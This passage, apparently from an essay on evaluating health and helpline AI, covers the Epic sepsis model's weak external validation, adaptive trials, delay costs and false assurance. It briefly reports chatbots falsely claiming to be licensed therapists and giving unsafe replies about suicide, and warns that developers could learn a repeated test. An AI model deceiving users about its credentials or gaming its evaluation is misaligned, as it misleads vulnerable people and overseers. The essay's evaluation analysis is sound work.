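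An ethics committee would have asked about this before the first message. But Koko may not have had to consult one, because American rules don't always cover private services, and a committee might have approved the feature with a clearer notice. A rehearsal could have shown how people feel when they learn that a machine helped write a kind message, though volunteers with invented troubles may mind less than real users. The messages' high ratings don't establish that they were safe, although no published evidence shows that they harmed anyone.

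### The Epic sepsis model

Epic supplies electronic record systems to many American hospitals. Hundreds of them used its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They measured an AUC of 0.63 on records from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

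At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but they were only 7% of the sepsis cases.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned its sepsis model as a hospital should before using it. The researchers and Epic also defined the onset of sepsis differently, which affects the scores. Tuning the threshold would change the balance between misses and false alarms, but it could not raise the AUC. In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

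A silent trial in each hospital would probably have exposed the weakness if it had counted only predictions made before staff suspected sepsis. An alert that follows a doctor's order for a blood test gives staff no new information. In 2024, another Michigan team found that the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell close to chance when they counted only predictions from before the blood culture. Some hospitals might still have passed the model because their patients and thresholds differed, and others had nobody to analyse the results.

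### Stages that outlast the model

AMIE's sessions ran from April to November 2025, and *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026, by which time Google had newer models. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes conventional randomised trials as too slow and static for algorithms that keep changing. It recommends adaptive trials, along with rules for when a warning from monitoring should trigger a formal study.

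In an adaptive platform trial, the team can add new versions of a system and drop weak ones while the trial continues. This avoids setting up a new trial for each version, but every version still needs its own participants. The team should also randomly assign participants among versions tested during the same period, because people who joined in January may differ from those who joined in June.

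Automated retesting saves more time but lets some faults through. Suppose a supplier updates its model every week, and one update in ten has a 1% miss rate. That makes about five faulty versions a year. The chance that at least one of them passes the 299-conversation test is 23%, the same as when one faulty assistant takes the test five times. The charity should also tell developers only whether a version passed, and replace some conversations regularly, so that they don't gradually learn the test.

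The team can also run stages in parallel. It can overlap rehearsals with the silent trial, and it can start laboratory work on the next version while the current one is in a live trial. The new version still can't be used live until all of these results are in.

These methods answer the objection well for laboratory tests, but only partly for tests with people, because those take as long as the participants need. A service may have to keep an older model that has passed and skip several newer versions. That seems acceptable for a helpline, unless a newer model fixes a dangerous fault in the old one.

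### People who already use untested chatbots

Many people already ask general-purpose chatbots for help with their mental health. At the FDA's meeting, the researchers Agnew and Ong presented evidence of unsafe replies about delusions and suicide, and said that some chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Withholding a safer, purpose-built system may therefore leave people relying on these chatbots.

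This is a good argument for choosing a realistic comparison. The charity could run the popular chatbots through its own laboratory tests, and if its assistant did much better, the charity would have a reason to start a supervised trial sooner. The argument doesn't justify skipping the trial, because many people on the charity's line would otherwise have reached a volunteer. People also tend to trust what is offered under a helpline's name, as visitors to NEDA's website had reason to trust Tessa.

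### The cost of delay

Waiting can harm people too. According to the FDA, 57.8 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness, and many of them don't get consistent treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. The argument could be right even though the Chamber's members include companies that would profit from faster approval.

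The charity can estimate when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose its present service fails 8% of people in crisis, because volunteers miss 3% and another 5% leave before anyone replies. A good assistant would fail 1%, and a faulty one 20%. With 2,000 crises a year, delaying a good assistant for a month would fail about 12 people it could have helped. Releasing a faulty one and leaving it uncorrected for a year would fail 240 more people than the present service does.

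If q is the chance that the assistant is faulty, and a month of testing would reveal the fault, testing is better when

240q > 11.7(1 − q), or q > 4.6%

After the failures described above, few people would put the chance of a serious fault in an untested system below 5%. A six-month test is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 23%, so the objection is much stronger against long stages than against testing in general. If good monitoring let the charity find and correct the fault within a month of release, even a one-month test would be worthwhile only if q were above 37%. But monitoring rarely finds missed crises that quickly. The calculation also gives equal weight to a person the assistant harms and a person it fails to help, while many ethics committees would give more weight to the person harmed.

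### False assurance

A system that has passed every stage may seem safer than the evidence shows. Users confide in it, staff check it less, and managers may cut the human service behind it. Abrams warned at the FDA's meeting that once the agency authorises an autonomous device, the company may use that authorisation as a legal defence against people it has harmed.

The usual reply is to publish the limits with the result. The charity could state which version passed, in which languages, under what supervision, and with what upper bound on missed crises. It could also give the result an expiry date and withdraw it whenever the model changes. These steps would help a hospital or regulator that reads the statement, but they would do little for a frightened user, who will see only the charity's name.

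The charity can protect that person better through how it runs the service than through the label. It can switch the assistant off automatically when the version differs from the one that passed, or when no counsellor is on duty. It can also keep enough volunteers to run the line without the assistant. Keeping them is expensive, and a charity that adopted the assistant to save money will be tempted to stop after the first good year.
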